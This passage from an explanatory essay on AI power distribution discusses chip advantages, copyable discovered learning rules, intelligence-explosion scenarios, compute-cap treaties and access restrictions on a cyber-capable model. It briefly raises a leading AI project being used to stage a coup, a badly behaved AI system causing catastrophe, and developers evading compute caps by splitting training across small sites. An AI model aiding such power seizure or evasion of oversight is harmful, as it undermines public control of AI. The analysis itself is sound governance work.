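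When inference becomes more efficient for everyone, a company with ten times its rival's chips can still run ten times as many copies of the same model. It could use them, for example, to find security flaws before an attacker does. Control of chips therefore keeps its value longest in work that depends on the amount of AI labour.

### Discovered learning methods

Machine-discovered learning methods may be expensive to find but almost free to copy. DeepMind's early rule, LPG, has about 200,000 parameters and would fit in a file smaller than a megabyte. Google's paper on AlphaEvolve includes its one-line scheduling formula, so anyone who runs a data centre can read it. Google DeepMind released the weights of Disco103, the stronger DiscoRL rule, so Gaspard and Luo could test it without repeating the search.

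A company could keep such a rule secret instead. An employee who leaves can explain an ordinary research idea to a new employer, but couldn't recite the 200,000 numbers that make up the rule. Rivals would have to steal the file or run their own search. Many companies could repeat the Disco103 search, since 10,000 H100s could do the computation in about two hours. Only a handful could afford a similar search on full-sized language models, so the rules that are most expensive to find would be the easiest to keep secret.

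Publishing a machine-discovered learning rule might not spread its benefits evenly. If the rule halved the compute needed for small training runs but cut it fiftyfold for the largest, everyone would benefit, but the leader's advantage would still grow. Researchers haven't measured how the savings from any discovered rule change with scale, so this route's effect on the distribution of AI is the hardest of the three to predict.

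### Who would control an intelligence explosion?

The stakes would be higher if AI began to speed up its own development. Davidson and colleagues argue that the distribution of power would then depend on whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating, or whether it would also take better chips or many more of them.

If software were enough, whoever started with the most chips and the best algorithms could pull far ahead. Some researchers expect this to happen in the United States and think that power could end up with one country or even one company. The leaders of the project that pulled ahead might also use its AI to stage a coup.

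This claim assumes that a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. If software efficiency keeps improving at today's rate of 3x a year, a rival eight months behind has software about half as efficient as the leader's. But in the earlier example with a return to research of 1.07, software became about a thousand times as efficient in eight months, so a rival that far behind would be starting just as the leader reached that point.

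The lead would last only if the rival could not copy the software. The rival would still have its own chips, so it could nearly catch up with a single theft of the leader's model and methods. The software gains from the explosion would also have to be large enough. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching physical limits, but they also find it plausible that a rapid explosion would slow down after a thousandfold gain. Rivals could then catch up, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop them. In addition, no company now has a dominant share of the chips.

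If acceleration also required better chips, the leader would depend on semiconductor companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Davidson and colleagues expect power to be more widely distributed in that case. The difference might be small, because near-monopolies such as ASML and TSMC dominate some stages of the supply chain. These companies could refuse to cooperate, but that would not give them control over the AI. Their influence would also shrink if AI learned to do their engineers' work, although the leader would still need their factories.

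An explosion that required many more chips would also involve mining, construction and energy production. Davidson and colleagues think China and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia could then play a large part, because they are willing and able to expand industry quickly. Davidson and colleagues also think authoritarian countries may have an advantage, since these countries can regulate less and may be able to save and invest more of their income.

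This argument assumes that the owners of mines, factories and power plants would keep control of them once AI and robots did the work. A company with far better robots could buy those businesses or demand a share in them. China would also start with few advanced chips, and the Gulf states have energy and money but no advanced chip industry. The strongest reason to expect power to spread more widely is that factories take years to build, which gives other developers time to benefit from better software. If software improvements cut the compute needed for a given model to a third each year, then after three years a developer with 1/27 of the leader's compute could match the leader's original model. Even then, power would be spread among governments and companies, and ordinary people may not have any more say.

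### Rules based on training compute

Governments can regulate large training runs more easily than most AI research, because those runs need thousands of chips in places that inspectors can find. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose this ability. He works at MIRI and bases his analysis on an international agreement MIRI researchers proposed. Under this agreement, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes AI more efficient. Countries would verify each other's compliance.

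Software progress would weaken such a ban, which would limit training to 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. The compute needed would fall to the limit in 6.3 years if training efficiency improved 3x a year, 3 years at 10x, and 1.7 years at 60x. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor much smaller groups of chips. Eight H100s, each achieving 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would take ten years to perform 10^24 FLOP but less than four days to perform 10^21. Developers might also evade the rules by training one model across many small sites.

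Barnett argues that training is the best point at which to intervene, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor how people use even small groups of chips.

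Barnett treats the concentration of chip production as an advantage. He recommends that governments export chip-making equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections and encourage small customers to rent chips through the cloud instead of buying them. These measures would make chips easier to monitor but would also leave small developers more dependent on a few cloud companies and governments.

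Forethought gives a reason to think a limit on training runs would last longer than Barnett fears. If most efficiency gains appear only in larger runs, stopping the growth of those runs also slows software progress. If the compute requirement halved every 13 months, the small-scale rate, a thousandfold fall would take 10.8 years instead of 6.3. Governments would then have less need to restrict research, the most intrusive part of the plan. A limit would also hold back distillation, because developers would have no new, stronger models to copy. But it would do less to slow gains from better data, which might explain much of the recent progress.

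The same evidence also counts against governments letting training runs grow while trying to hold back new algorithms. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. Larger runs make good methods easier to notice, so researchers would probably find them anyway.

Compute limits can also miss specialised systems. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a ten-thousandth of the proposed limit. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon. They still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest general-purpose models, so oversight of the biggest developers would address the worst risks for a time. Governments could use that time to prepare defences, for example by using the leading models to find and fix security flaws before weaker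 models can exploit them. This approach would not work where attack is much easier than defence, as may be true of biological weapons.

People also disagree about whether a few developers are safer than many. If one badly behaved system could cause a catastrophe, each additional developer adds to the risk. But if well-behaved systems can protect people from the others, having many of them may help. Concentration also creates a danger that the few in control will abuse their power. Compute limits affect how much time there is to resolve this disagreement.

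### Restricting access by decision

Companies can limit access to a capability even when chips are cheap and methods are public. In September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

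A developer that offers a model over the internet lets people who could never afford to train one use it for a small fee, but the developer can still raise the price, block certain requests or close an account. A developer that publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, permanently gives up that control.

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) describes such decisions as a form of private governance. A provider's terms of service can determine what research people may do and who loses access. He considers this most harmful when people depend on the service, cannot easily replace it, cannot see how the provider makes decisions, and cannot effectively appeal them. His article reviews law and policy and does not measure how often this happens. OpenAI's restriction has a clear safety purpose, but outsiders still depend on the company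 to decide who counts as a trusted user.

Such a restriction is effective only until another developer releases an equally capable model without it. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that gap stayed the same, they would match Astra's cyber capabilities between January and April 2027. Catching up could take longer, because other developers cannot distil capabilities that OpenAI does not let them use.
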